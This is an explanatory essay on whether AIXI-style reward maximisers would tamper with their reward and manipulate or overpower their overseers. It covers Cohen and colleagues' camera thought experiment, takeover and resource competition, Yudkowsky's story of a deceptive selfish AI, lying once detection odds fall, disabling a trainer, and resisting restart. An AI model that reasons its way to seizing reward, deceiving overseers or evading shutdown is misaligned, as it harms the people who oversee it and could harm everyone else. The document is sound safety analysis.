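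Ring and Orseau acknowledge that most of these results are informal arguments, and those about survival and the knowledge-seeker concern agents that already know their environment. The results also assume that the box already exists. Ring and Orseau thought it likely that a real agent would find some equivalent, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward, because it would have so much control over its immediate surroundings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a similar example in animals. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains to increase reward directly.

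### Replacing the people who give the reward

Reinforcement learning produces agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. That isn't a human goal, so Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, expected very intelligent agents of this kind to work at cross-purposes to people. Such an agent would treat a human rewarder as a means of getting reward and replace her if it found something more reliable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point about AIXI, which would get more reward by taking control of the reward button than by working out what the person in charge of it wants.

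This can happen even if the overseers make no mistakes. In the warehouse example, the overseer was right to give honest work a reward of only 0.8 a day. A machine that pressed the button all day would give the agent 1 a day. With 1,000 days ahead, the agent could spend up to 200 of them building the machine, receiving no reward, and still end up with at least as much in total as it would get from honest work.

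Dewey proposed value learners instead, which treat experience as evidence about what to value. Someone who wants to keep the reward can reply that the agent has to learn what its reward depends on. If every reward it received came from a satisfied overseer, it might conclude that satisfying her produces reward, and never consider the button separately.

### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) answer that reply in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Their thought experiment assumes that the problem of measuring what people want is already solved. A magic box, which is never wrong, displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

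The agent has to learn how its actions affect the reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses it could form. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box. The proximal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera records. Distal means far from the agent's own computation, and proximal means close to it. Others of the same kind include the hypothesis that the reward equals the number that travels down a particular wire.

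An agent that believed the distal hypothesis would try to make the world as good as possible. But so far the camera has only seen what the box displayed, so both hypotheses have predicted every reward correctly. As with the two-button programs that agreed for a hundred cycles, their relative odds stay where the prior put them. More training of the same kind doesn't help, however careful it is, because even a perfect record of rewarding only real improvements fits both hypotheses equally well. This is what Cohen and colleagues mean when they write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

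The agent could test the two hypotheses by holding in front of the camera a piece of paper with a number different from the one on the box. The reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the distal hypothesis. No experiment could have the opposite result, because the number on the box reaches the agent only through the camera.

One of the interviewers suggested showing the agent such papers during training and telling it that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the overseers would need a signal to tell it that, such as a button. The agent could then believe that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. That hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the original, but it fits the new data just as well. He thought it might be worth studying whether enough such complications could make an agent disregard the proximal hypothesis altogether.

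Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, had applied a shorter version of the argument to AIXI itself. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Because this hypothesis is true, they wrote, it would probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs, and AIXI would then take over the world and give itself the maximum reward if it could. But a true hypothesis becomes more probable relative to a rival only when the two make different predictions, and ordinary training might never produce such a case. The 2022 paper addresses this gap by asking whether the agent would create such a case itself.

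### What a test is worth

Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.8 a step by improving the world. It gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of only 0.1. If that hypothesis is right, a paper with a 1 on it would earn the agent 0.2 more per step. Trying the paper takes one step, which costs at most 0.8, and leaves 999 steps in which to use the result. The expected gain from knowing the answer is

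$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times 999 \approx 20$$

so the test is easily worth its cost. If the hypothesis turns out to be wrong, the agent goes back to improving the world and has lost one step.

In general, a test that gives up $c$ in reward is worthwhile if $p \cdot g \cdot n > c$, where $p$ is the probability of the proximal hypothesis, $g$ the gain per step if it is true, and $n$ the number of steps left after the test. With 999 steps left, any probability above 0.4 per cent is enough. If the probability is 10 per cent, the agent needs more than 40 steps after the test. In an extreme case that Cohen gives, an agent that considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other, and cares only about its next five rewards, shouldn't test them.

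The agent could lose far more than one step's reward. Overseers who find a sheet of paper over the camera may switch the agent off for good, losing it nearly 800 in reward. In this example, the test is a bad idea if the chance of that is more than about 2.3 per cent. Cohen responds to this kind of objection in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He thinks anyone who says the test would sacrifice too much reward has to show why a brilliant agent could find no way to run it with little loss. The agent may not need to experiment at all. If glare on the lens once made the camera read 0.9 while the box displayed 0.4, the agent would receive 0.9 and could work out what had happened from its other observations.

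Cohen also noticed that the 2022 argument assumes the agent can test its hypotheses, which the paper had not stated separately. An agent that stopped seeing its rewards, and knew that it had, could never find out which hypothesis was right. It would maximise a weighted average of the reward under each, for example by putting a 1 in front of the camera and guarding it while also improving the world as much as it could. Cohen concedes that he could have made this clearer, but says that a test nobody can run has, in a sense, an infinite cost.

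### The six assumptions

The paper's conclusion, that a sufficiently advanced agent would take over the world to secure its reward, rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent does "at least human-level hypothesis generation" about how its unknown environment works. Without this, it might never think of the proximal hypothesis.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding. Without this, it might not run a test even if the test was clearly worthwhile.
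3. An advanced agent probably doesn't have a large inductive bias against the proximal hypothesis and in favour of the distal one. Such a bias would make the proximal hypothesis too improbable to be worth testing.
4. The cost of an experiment to tell the two apart is small according to both hypotheses. Otherwise the agent would leave the question open.
5. If we can't conceivably find theoretical arguments that rule out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions. The step from wanting control of the reward to being able to get it needs this.
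6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible. The agent needs this because people would try to stop it.

The first assumption is hard to reject for a very capable agent. As *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out, people can see perfectly well how such exploits lead to reward, and there is no principled reason why an advanced system designed to maximise reward couldn't see it too. (Whether training produces agents that try to maximise reward in the first place is a separate dispute.)

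AIXI satisfies the first two assumptions by definition. Whether the third holds depends on the choice of universal computer, and whether the fourth and fifth hold depends on AIXI's environment. The sixth is less certain than it looks, because a bad prior could stop AIXI from ever trying to tamper, just as a bad prior could stop it from making threats.

Four of the six assumptions are only that something is likely or probable, so the conclusion could be false even if all six are true. If each of those four things had a 90 per cent chance of happening, and they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 66 per cent.

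### From the camera to competition for energy

An agent that has confirmed the proximal hypothesis can't secure its reward just by taping a 1 to the camera, because someone would remove the number. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a version in which the agent gets its reward when the camera detects a human smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens and has a reason to eliminate anyone who might remove it. The article compares this to heroin addiction, except that the agent's thinking remains unimpaired.

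Cohen expects an agent that can't yet overpower people to leave the camera alone. In the interview, he said that any misbehaviour short of overpowering them would get it switched off, which would be a poor way to maximise long-term reward. By "sufficiently advanced" he means able to take over the world. He doesn't expect merely human-level AI to be an existential threat, except by helping to create more advanced AI.

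Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent would compete with people for every resource, even if securing the camera against them took only a finite effort. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain that the agent never stops trying to raise the probability that the camera will see a 1 forever. More energy can always reduce the remaining risk of damage from asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering humans, but people need some of that energy to grow food. Cohen and Hutter argue that if the agent can win the competition for energy, it would leave none for human survival.

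The obvious objection is that the agent should be satisfied. The reward can't go above 1, and once it is at 1 on every step there seems to be nothing left to do. Cohen's answer is that the agent maximises expected reward, and its expectation is never quite at the maximum. In his example, it could raise its chance of full reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. If failure means losing everything, and the agent gets one reward a day, that is worth

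$$365{,}000{,}000 \times (10^{-6} - 10^{-7}) \approx 330$$

or nearly a year of full reward. People usually find it wasteful to spend a fortune on such a small improvement, but the agent's equation doesn't count energy as a cost.

This is a good answer to the idea that a limit on reward makes an agent content, but it doesn't show that the agent would always try to expand, because expanding is risky too. Suppose the agent has secretly tampered with its reward and gets 1 a year, with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of being discovered and switched off for good. It could instead try to take over the world, with a 10 per cent chance of losing everything and, if it succeeds, 1 a year with no further risk. Over 100 years, hiding earns about 95 and the takeover 90. The takeover is better only beyond about 215 years. Cohen himself says that doing something unprecedented is less attractive when things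 are already going extremely well. He was explaining why the agent wouldn't take its own computer apart, but going to war with humanity would be just as unprecedented.

Exact maximisation also matters here. Leike and Hutter's limit-computable version of AIXI only needs to choose a nearly optimal action, so once its expected reward is close enough to the maximum, its definition no longer requires it to prefer stronger defences. The definition doesn't rule them out either, so the agent might stop or continue strengthening them.

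The interviewers also asked why the agent wouldn't do something easier, such as hacking its own memory so that it always reads 1. Cohen said that it might, but that this wouldn't be enough under any hypothesis about its reward. If people noticed, they would switch the agent off the next day and the reward would stop, so the agent would have to secure the computer as well. He also thinks the agent wouldn't rewrite its own code to make itself believe the distal hypothesis, because rejecting a hypothesis that might be right could lose it a lot of reward.

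Other AI systems might be able to keep such an agent in check, but Cohen expects this to fail if they are also reward maximisers that plan far ahead. The most capable agent could offer to take over the world and secure the maximum reward for all of them, and the others would have no reason to refuse. Two evenly matched agents could make the same arrangement, because a system that deflects comets protects both their rewards. Overseers could instead reward one agent for thwarting the other, but Cohen considers this unstable. He compares it to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides and hoping the balls collide above the basket every time. His argument is less convincing for guards that don't maximise long-term reward, since they might place no value on full reward forever.

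### Priors that favour the intended hypothesis

Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for some agents. To a program that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about the planet Earth, a computer that simulates chess games and a memory cell that records who won. The program would take the simple hypothesis for granted and never look for a way to test it. A test would also be hard to run using only chess moves.

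The universal prior gives a rough estimate of how large the bias has to be for AIXI. In the example with 999 steps left, the test stops being worthwhile once the proximal hypothesis is eight bits (about one character of text) longer than the distal one. With a difference of 30 bits, the test would be worthwhile only if the agent looked more than four billion steps ahead. So a small bias could protect people from an agent with a fairly short horizon, but each doubling of the horizon cancels about one more bit.

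The bias may not favour the distal hypothesis at all. An agent that works in the real world needs a detailed model of objects such as cameras and computers anyway. The two hypotheses then share almost all of their length, and differ mainly in which number in the model is the reward. Cohen argues that such an agent needs to add very little to include the proximal hypothesis. He also compares a strong bias against it to dogmatism, because an agent that dismisses one reasonable hypothesis without evidence probably dismisses many others, and would be less competent as a result. This is plausible as a general rule, but it doesn't rule out designing an agent that is open-minded about everything except the source of its reward.

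Developers could also keep their agents in artificial worlds, where the intended hypothesis has the advantage. Systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, show that solving a narrow problem can be very useful. Cohen replies that people had to identify those problems first. An AI advanced enough to be dangerous could identify them better than people can, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to an artificial world. That is a prediction about what developers will find profitable, so it is less certain than the mathematics.

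### How likely the assumptions are to fail

In his essay for a Future Fund prize, Cohen quantified these doubts. He imagined that at least ten groups run extremely advanced agents without trying to avoid the six assumptions, and asked what share of those agents would happen to violate each one. For some assumptions he considered several possible shares.

| Assumption | Fails for at least this share of agents | Cohen's credence |
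|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level hypotheses | 5% | 10% |
| 2. Rational learning | 40%; 80%; 90% | 40%; 10%; 5% |
| 3. No large bias | 35%; 75%; 90% | 25%; 10%; 3% |
| 4. Cheap test | 30%; 70%; 90% | 30%; 10%; 3% |
| 5. Seizing control is possible | 10% | 15% |
| 6. The agent beats people | 1% | 5% |

Cohen chose these figures to be more optimistic than his real estimates, as ones he would still defend against someone more hopeful. He considered the second assumption the most likely to fail for a substantial share of agents, partly because developers often train systems to stay close to human behaviour for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. He had also deliberately designed an agent that violates it. The 2022 paper reviews several remedies of this kind, including short planning horizons, which make the reward lost by running a test large relative to the reward still to come.

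Even if most agents violate at least one of the six assumptions, that might not prevent a catastrophe, because a single agent that satisfies them all could be enough to cause one. Cohen gave a credence of only 10 per cent to every agent violating at least one assumption. He added 20 per cent for governments successfully enforcing laws against dangerous agents, 28 per cent for a smaller group stopping everyone else from deploying them, and 3 per cent for hardly anyone being careless enough to run one. These add up to a 61 per cent chance of survival, which leaves at least 39 per cent for catastrophe.

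Most of that 61 per cent comes from people preventing dangerous agents from running, and only 10 points come from the assumptions failing by luck. The calculation also treats catastrophe as certain once an agent satisfies all six assumptions. Someone who thought the argument had a 30 per cent chance of failing at that point, perhaps because hiding is safer than conquest, would reduce the 39 per cent to about 27. Cohen would raise the figure somewhat, since an advanced AI that avoids this argument could still be dangerous for other reasons.

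## The view that upbringing and long-term prudence could keep it honest

Hutter co-wrote the argument about the camera, but he had earlier expected AIXI to leave its reward signal alone. In his 2005 book, just after the warning about manipulated teachers, he considered an agent that has no people to manipulate and whose reward serves its survival. Such an agent might hack into its own reward, but Hutter thought it would probably resist because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He compared it to most people, who avoid hard drugs because the long-term consequences are catastrophic.

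Suppose a robot gets its reward from its battery gauge. If it rewires the gauge to read full, it gets the maximum reward until the battery runs out and nothing afterwards. An agent that looks far enough ahead drives to the charger instead. A long horizon made blackmail worthwhile in the warehouse example, but here it gives the agent a reason not to tamper with the gauge.

Hutter also thought upbringing was important. In 2012 he imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain living among people. Its reward would combine its own well-being, such as its battery level and physical condition, with rewards and punishments from teachers. It would start with almost no knowledge, so it would need a protected childhood, like the young of higher animals, with suitable lessons and reward shaping (rewarding small steps towards the behaviour the teachers want). He thought even crude teachers would be good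 enough, as long as their rewards tended to favour the right behaviour.

He then listed questions whose answers probably depend on that childhood. He thought AIXI would trust a teacher. He thought it probably would not take drugs, by which he meant hacking its reward, because it would die and lose its future reward. However, he referred readers to Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box, which points the other way. He thought AIXI would probably kill itself if its teachers had raised it to believe in heaven, but probably not if they had raised it to believe in hell. He left open whether it would be a psychopath or a friend, and whether it would manipulate its teachers. He had been asking such questions since at least 2009, when The New Atlantis reported on his talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. He said most of these questions were unexplored, and wanted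 researchers to investigate some of them rigorously before anyone risked the experiment.

So Hutter claimed that AIXI's conduct depends on its history as well as its equation, which is certainly true because the history appears in the equation. He never claimed that AIXI was safe.

### Teaching values by experience

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher then building a system named Novamente, had a more detailed plan for teaching a machine values. In an essay on AI morality, he argued against programming in moral rules, because a complex, self-organising system might delete them or reinterpret their terms (Goertzel, 2002). He preferred to wire in only very abstract values, such as creating new patterns and preserving old ones that had proved useful. The system would have to learn concern for life and for the happiness of others from experience, since a newborn system has no concept of life or happiness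 to attach a value to.

Novamente had a component called the PleasureNode that acted like the brain's pleasure signals, and the system's simplest goal was to increase the PleasureNode's satisfaction. Finding new patterns would raise it automatically. Teachers could also raise it directly, and would do so whenever the system was in the presence of living things and happy people, until it learned that these were valuable. Goertzel considered waiting until the system had formed its own concept of human happiness and then linking that concept to the PleasureNode by hand. But he expected the concept to be spread across the system and hard to find, and he thought later self-modification would probably undo the link.

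He said it was "anybody's guess" whether a system that repeatedly rewrote itself would keep its values, though he thought abstract values were more likely to last. He expected to learn much more from experiments with moderately intelligent systems than from speculation.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, added something like a curriculum. They thought a system should learn to share with its peers before anyone teaches it about justice. Its teachers should follow their own principles where it can see them, and should explain their rewards and reproaches. They planned to let human players teach computer-controlled characters in a shared virtual world. They also wanted the theory of AI ethics to develop alongside the systems, and wanted this work to start soon, before people less concerned with ethics could rush ahead.

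The approach is attractive because children learn ethics in roughly this way, and nobody has a formal theory of morality to program in instead. But Goertzel and Pitt didn't think anyone could guarantee the result. They remarked that even a human who could outwit the rest of humanity might abandon ethical behaviour in favour of personal wants.

### The 2003 exchange

Yudkowsky had raised much the same worry in 2003, on a mailing list for AI researchers, where he used AIXI to test Goertzel's approach. He summarised the approach as the belief that programmers will learn what they need to know about morality by raising a young AI. Goertzel called this almost a good summary, but said it missed how uncertain he was. He was not at all sure an informal theory would be enough, and was open to discovering later that he needed a systematic one. Yudkowsky replied that a programmer without a systematic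 theory can't tell whether he needs one, because some mistakes give no warning until it is too late to correct them.

His example was a programmer who believes that morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI can improve itself only at a steady pace. The programmer builds a purely selfish AI, tells it that cooperation serves its interests, and punishes it when it doesn't cooperate. While the AI is weak, cooperation does serve its interests, so it cooperates, and the programmer concludes that the lessons are working.

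In Yudkowsky's story, the AI eventually becomes intelligent enough to notice two mistakes the programmer has made. A superintelligence gains more from turning people into computing material than from trading with them, and its intelligence can grow much faster than the programmer expects. By then the AI also understands deception, because explaining the logic of selfish cooperation requires explaining what cooperation has to guard against. It makes up a plausible theory of how people and AIs will grow rich together, and offers to design a much better antibiotic if the programmer lets it experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, it has turned the whole solar system into computing material.

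In an earlier message, Yudkowsky called this "silent catastrophic failure". The goal never changes, and the AI behaves as the programmer expects for as long as the programmer could still intervene.

In that earlier message he had also proposed a test to Goertzel. He asked whether Goertzel would count it as a practice loss, and accept that he was not yet ready to build an AI beyond human level, if shown that his strategy would wipe out humanity when applied to AIXI and he hadn't seen this himself. AIXI was useful for this test because its definition is complete. The defender of an unfinished system can always appeal to a feature it will have later.

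Goertzel answered that message before Yudkowsky gave the example of the selfish AI. He agreed that AI morality was a deep and difficult problem, and credited Yudkowsky with demonstrating this. He also agreed that silent failure could clearly happen, but nothing he had read in Yudkowsky's work gave him even a rough idea of how likely it was. He hadn't thought very hard about AIXI. He was writing between a funding meeting and a paper on genetics, and he didn't think that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments showed much about what he and his team would notice in Novamente, which they understood far better.

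In the reply that contained the example, Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't formally prove how people would go wrong, but said that every mistake about AI morality he had seen could lead to this kind of failure. His stronger claim, that morality cannot arise in an AI by accident, rested on a theory he hadn't written down. Goertzel couldn't check that theory, so he had good reason not to share Yudkowsky's confidence in it. His familiarity with Novamente was a weaker defence, because good behaviour misleads the programmer in the example, and knowing a system well prevents this only if it includes knowing what the system is aiming at.

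### What training changes in AIXI

Let $h$ be everything that has happened to AIXI so far, including its upbringing. The value it gives to a policy $\pi$ is

$$V^\pi(h) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu(h)\, V_\nu^\pi(h)$$

where $w_\nu(h)$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu$ after that history, and $V_\nu^\pi(h)$ is the future reward the policy would earn if $\nu$ were true. Teachers can change the weights. They can also change the situation from which each hypothesis predicts the future. But $V$ adds up reward whatever they do, because no lesson can replace the reward in that sum with honesty or the teacher's happiness.

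Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as starting out uncertain about its reward function as well as its environment. Teachers can therefore teach it which events bring reward, but this doesn't let them give it whatever aim they like. If honest reports have always brought reward, AIXI expects them to do so again and sends more of them, but it stops as soon as it expects something else to bring more reward.

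*The Problem with AIXI* gives the example of a trainer who tries to teach AIXI to stay away from a cliff by pressing a punishment button as it gets closer. AIXI notices that the trainer's hands move towards the button just before each punishment. It suspects that the punishments will stop if the hands are gone, tests this when it can, and finds that it is right. The trainer wanted AIXI to learn that cliffs are bad, but it learned the more accurate lesson that going near the cliff is bad when the trainer is there.

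Lessons in honesty have the same weakness. Suppose an honest report earns 0.8 a day, a lie that nobody notices earns 1, and a lie that someone notices earns 0 for ten days. With a probability $q$ that someone notices, lying pays when

$$0.2\,(1-q) > 8q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < \frac{0.2}{8.2} \approx 2.4\%$$

Teachers have an advantage at first, because they only have to catch about one lie in forty, and a young agent that knows little about them will lie badly. If they catch every lie, AIXI also can't tell from its own experience whether they punish all lies or only the ones they notice. But their chance of noticing a lie falls as the agent learns more about them, and below that threshold of 2.4 per cent the same upbringing produces a liar.

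Hutter's remark about heaven and hell suggests a better way to use upbringing. Teachers could raise AIXI to believe that manipulation leads to the lowest possible reward forever. If honest work earns 0.8 a day, successful manipulation earns 1, and the lowest reward is 0, AIXI stays honest as long as it gives this warning a probability of more than 20 per cent. If the lowest reward is −99, the probability only needs to be above 0.2 per cent. AIXI would have no reason to test the warning, because a single test could leave it with the lowest reward forever. Its good behaviour would be stable and wouldn't require it to care about anyone.

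It is difficult to get AIXI to believe the warning and keep believing it. Teachers who want an obedient agent would give the warning whether or not it was true, so hearing it is weak evidence. AIXI can also learn from what happens to others. Suppose it starts by giving the warning a probability of one half, and each case of unpunished manipulation it sees is twice as likely if the warning is false. Three such observations are enough to make manipulation worthwhile when the lowest reward is 0, and nine when it is −99. Harsher threats delay this, but if the warning is false, the evidence against it keeps accumulating.

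These results don't automatically apply to Novamente. Goertzel expected his system to rewrite itself, so its values could change, and teaching might have given it new aims. But its PleasureNode worked much like a reward, and its teachers' direct access to that node was much like a reward button. If Novamente had learned to value happy people only as a sign that pleasure was coming, Yudkowsky's objection would have applied to it too.

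### Whether seizing the reward is like taking drugs

Prudence is a separate defence, because it works even if AIXI cares only about reward. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 a day from honest work, runs a risk $h$ of destruction every day, and counts all its future reward equally. It can then expect $0.8/h$ in total. If it seizes the signal it gets 1 a day, but its daily risk becomes $h'$, so it can expect $1/h'$. Seizing the signal is better when

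$$\frac{1}{h'} > \frac{0.8}{h} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h' < 1.25\,h$$

If seizing the signal raises the daily risk by more than a quarter, Hutter is right and a prudent agent leaves the signal alone. The risk rises by that much for the robot that tampers with its only battery gauge, and for an agent whose overseers would soon find out and switch it off.

An agent that can protect itself, however, no longer has to work for its reward once it seizes the signal, so it can spend all its time keeping its batteries charged and its overseers away from the switch. If this makes it less likely to lose power or be switched off than before, prudence becomes a reason to seize the signal. As Ring and Orseau noted, falsifying the reward needn't stop the agent from watching for threats. The robot in the example could make one gauge read full and use another to decide when to recharge.

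Drugs are dangerous to people partly because they damage the brain's ability to plan, whereas AIXI could falsify its reward number without damaging its planning. People also have reasons to refuse drugs that have nothing to do with survival. Hibbard has suggested that they foresee how addiction would change their motives, and dislike the change by the standards of their current motives. Someone might refuse a safe drug because it would make them stop caring about their children. AIXI has no motive of this kind, so it would refuse to falsify its reward only while doing so was dangerous.

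AIXI may also come to take that danger less seriously. The probabilities its mixture gives to all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Hutter and two colleagues proposed in 2016 that the shortfall is AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. They proved that the agent becomes more confident of surviving over time. An argument that relies on AIXI expecting that it could die is therefore strongest early in the agent's life, when it is also least able to seize anything.

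Hutter's comparison was about an agent with no people to manipulate, so it doesn't show that prudence would keep AIXI honest towards its teachers, and he didn't say that it would. An agent can successfully threaten its teachers without damaging its body, code or source of reward.

### The dispute over what Hutter had conceded

In 2012 Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, wrote that after discussions with the institute's staff, Hutter had come to realise that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. A forum reader who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this. Hutter replied, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions," and gave the reader permission to correct the record.

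Yudkowsky told the reader to publish the denial along with his own answer. He said that Hutter tended to talk himself out of conclusions and need convincing again, and that people often believe they have always held their present views. He accepted that he might have misremembered, but said he clearly recalled Hutter responding to the problem with a version of AIXI that had an extremely steep discount. This version would sit in its box pressing its button unless it expected someone to disturb it within five seconds. He suggested that the two of them start again with a recorded conversation.

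Carl Shulman had seemed to support Yudkowsky's account, but it turned out that in the conversation he remembered overhearing, Yudkowsky was talking with Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, rather than with Hutter.

Hutter's public statements fit his denial. In his list of questions from the same year, he treated both manipulation and friendliness as unsettled. By one listener's account, he had said at a conference in 2010 that he could prove in some cases, but not all, that AIXI wouldn't seize its reward. These statements don't settle what he said in private. He later co-authored two papers that come close to the view he had denied holding, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* and the longer paper that followed it in 2021. Both papers predict that AIXI would seize its reward.

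### What Hutter has said since

Hutter's recent work relies more on redesigning the agent than on raising it well. Everitt and Hutter (2018) classified the ways reward learners can go wrong, including wireheading, and described how to remove each one. In a 2024 keynote on the safety of superintelligence, Hutter again compared seizing reward to taking drugs, but this time to explain why an agent might do it. According to a listener's summary, he cited a theorem that an unconstrained agent would inevitably seize its reward, and invited doctoral students to prove or disprove his conjecture that it would then keep protecting itself and acquiring resources. The listener guessed instead that the agent would settle into a state of bliss that needed hardly any resources. That would be a strange choice for an agent that values future reward, since its bliss could end at any time if nobody defended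 it.

Most of the remedies in the talk change what the agent maximises, how far ahead it looks or how it explores. One of them keeps a teacher by having the agent assume the worst about actions it isn't sure of and leave risky decisions to a human mentor. Her influence comes from a rule in the agent's design, so it doesn't depend on the agent having learned to respect her.

Hutter also described an agent that would want to shut itself down if it became too powerful. AIXI treats death as a reward of 0 forever, so whether it prefers to die depends on whether the rewards it expects are above or below 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, a thousand days of honest work at 0.8 are worth 800, and the agent would lose all of that by dying. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the same work earns −0.2 a day, or −200 in total, and the agent would prefer death. The subtraction doesn't change how it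 ranks futures of the same length. While it is too weak to switch itself off, the best it can do is work well to make its rewards less negative. Once it is strong enough, it shuts itself down. Hutter preferred this to an explicit tripwire because a clever agent might get around a tripwire but would not want to get around its own incentive.

In the forum thread *Has anyone reviewed Marcus Hutter's ASI Safety via suicide?*, a commenter who had read the slides but not watched the whole talk objected that such an agent might still seek power. Its makers want it to work, so it might overpower them to stop them from keeping it in existence. In the example, if they would otherwise restart it for those thousand days, it would accept almost 200 days at the worst reward of −1 to make its shutdown permanent. The design therefore works best if its makers are willing to let it stay shut down.

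*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) now treats safety as part of the theory of AIXI. It ends with the questions of whether people can build superintelligent agents, whether they inevitably will, and what the consequences might be. In the keynote, Hutter said many questions about AIXI remained open. In 2012 he had expected the answers to depend on the agent's upbringing, but most of the safeguards he now proposes have to be in place before anyone starts to teach it.

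## The view that AIXI is a poor guide to real agents

Whether AIXI would manipulate its overseers matters outside mathematics only if AIXI resembles agents that people might build. Some people doubt that it does because of how trained systems behave in experiments. Two other objections come from the theory itself. AIXI's behaviour depends on its starting beliefs far more than its reputation as an unbiased agent suggests, and it doesn't treat itself as part of the world it acts on. Hutter and his collaborators did much of the work behind both objections.

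### The choice of computer

The universal prior depends on the choice of universal computer, because a program can be short on one machine and long on another. This hardly matters for prediction, because a translator program lets one machine run the other's programs, so switching machines changes the number of prediction errors by at most a constant. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so it can recover from a bad prior, but an agent learns little about the actions it never takes.

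Their first example is an agent with two possible actions and a lifetime of $m$ cycles. On the machine they construct, every program starts with $m$ extra bits, each of which decides whether the machine swaps the two actions in one of the cycles. All strings of these bits are equally likely, so both actions have the same expected result. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The machine is unnatural, since it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime grows but the machine stays the same.

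Leike and Hutter also reconsidered Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, even a policy of doing nothing. Suppose a rival beats some policy $\pi$ in this sense. The two must choose differently after some history. One computable environment produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever to an agent that chooses as $\pi$ does and 0 for ever to any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't beat $\pi$.

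The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence has a similar weakness. The machine can be chosen so that an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, because what counts as intelligent depends on the choice of machine.

### Building a dogmatic prior

Their most important example for AI safety is the dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow a policy of the designer's choosing. The construction has five steps:

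1. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, an ordinary Bayes mixture $\xi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent's actions match $\pi$. After the first action that doesn't match, $\nu$ pays 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
3. Combine the two into a new mixture, $\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. It is still universal, because every hypothesis that had some weight in $\xi$ still has some.
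4. Let the agent learn. While it follows $\pi$, both parts of the mixture give the same probability to everything that happens, so no evidence can shift their relative weights. The share of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and that of $\xi$ at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.
5. Compare the agent's options, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Following $\pi$ has the same value under both parts. Any other action is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value is at most

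$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects this to earn more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI is about 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell, and no disobedient action can be worth more than 0.0099. It will stay with a policy that earns an average of 0.02 even if another would earn 1.

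In one illustration, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this dogma averages one third forever, while guessing by coin toss would average one half. An agent with a horizon of one step succeeds, because once it has learned enough to tell that the policy is about to guess wrong, it loses nothing by disobeying.

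### Whether a dogma could keep AIXI honest

The construction works for any computable policy, including one that runs the warehouse honestly and never threatens anyone. Honest work there earned 0.8 a day. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, AIXI expects less than 0.01 from blackmail on the same scale, so it keeps working honestly however far ahead it looks.

This restrains AIXI more than a warning from its teachers would, because AIXI would stop believing the warning once it had seen enough manipulation go unpunished. The dogma survives such observations because $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same predictions about what happens to everyone else, and differ only on what would follow the agent's own disobedience.

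The main difficulty is that someone has to write the policy down. Leike and Hutter's bound on the extra bits needed to turn an ordinary machine into a dogmatic one includes the full length of the policy's shortest description. The policy has to specify an action for every history that could arise while the agent follows it. People who had a program for decent conduct in all those situations could run it and wouldn't need AIXI.

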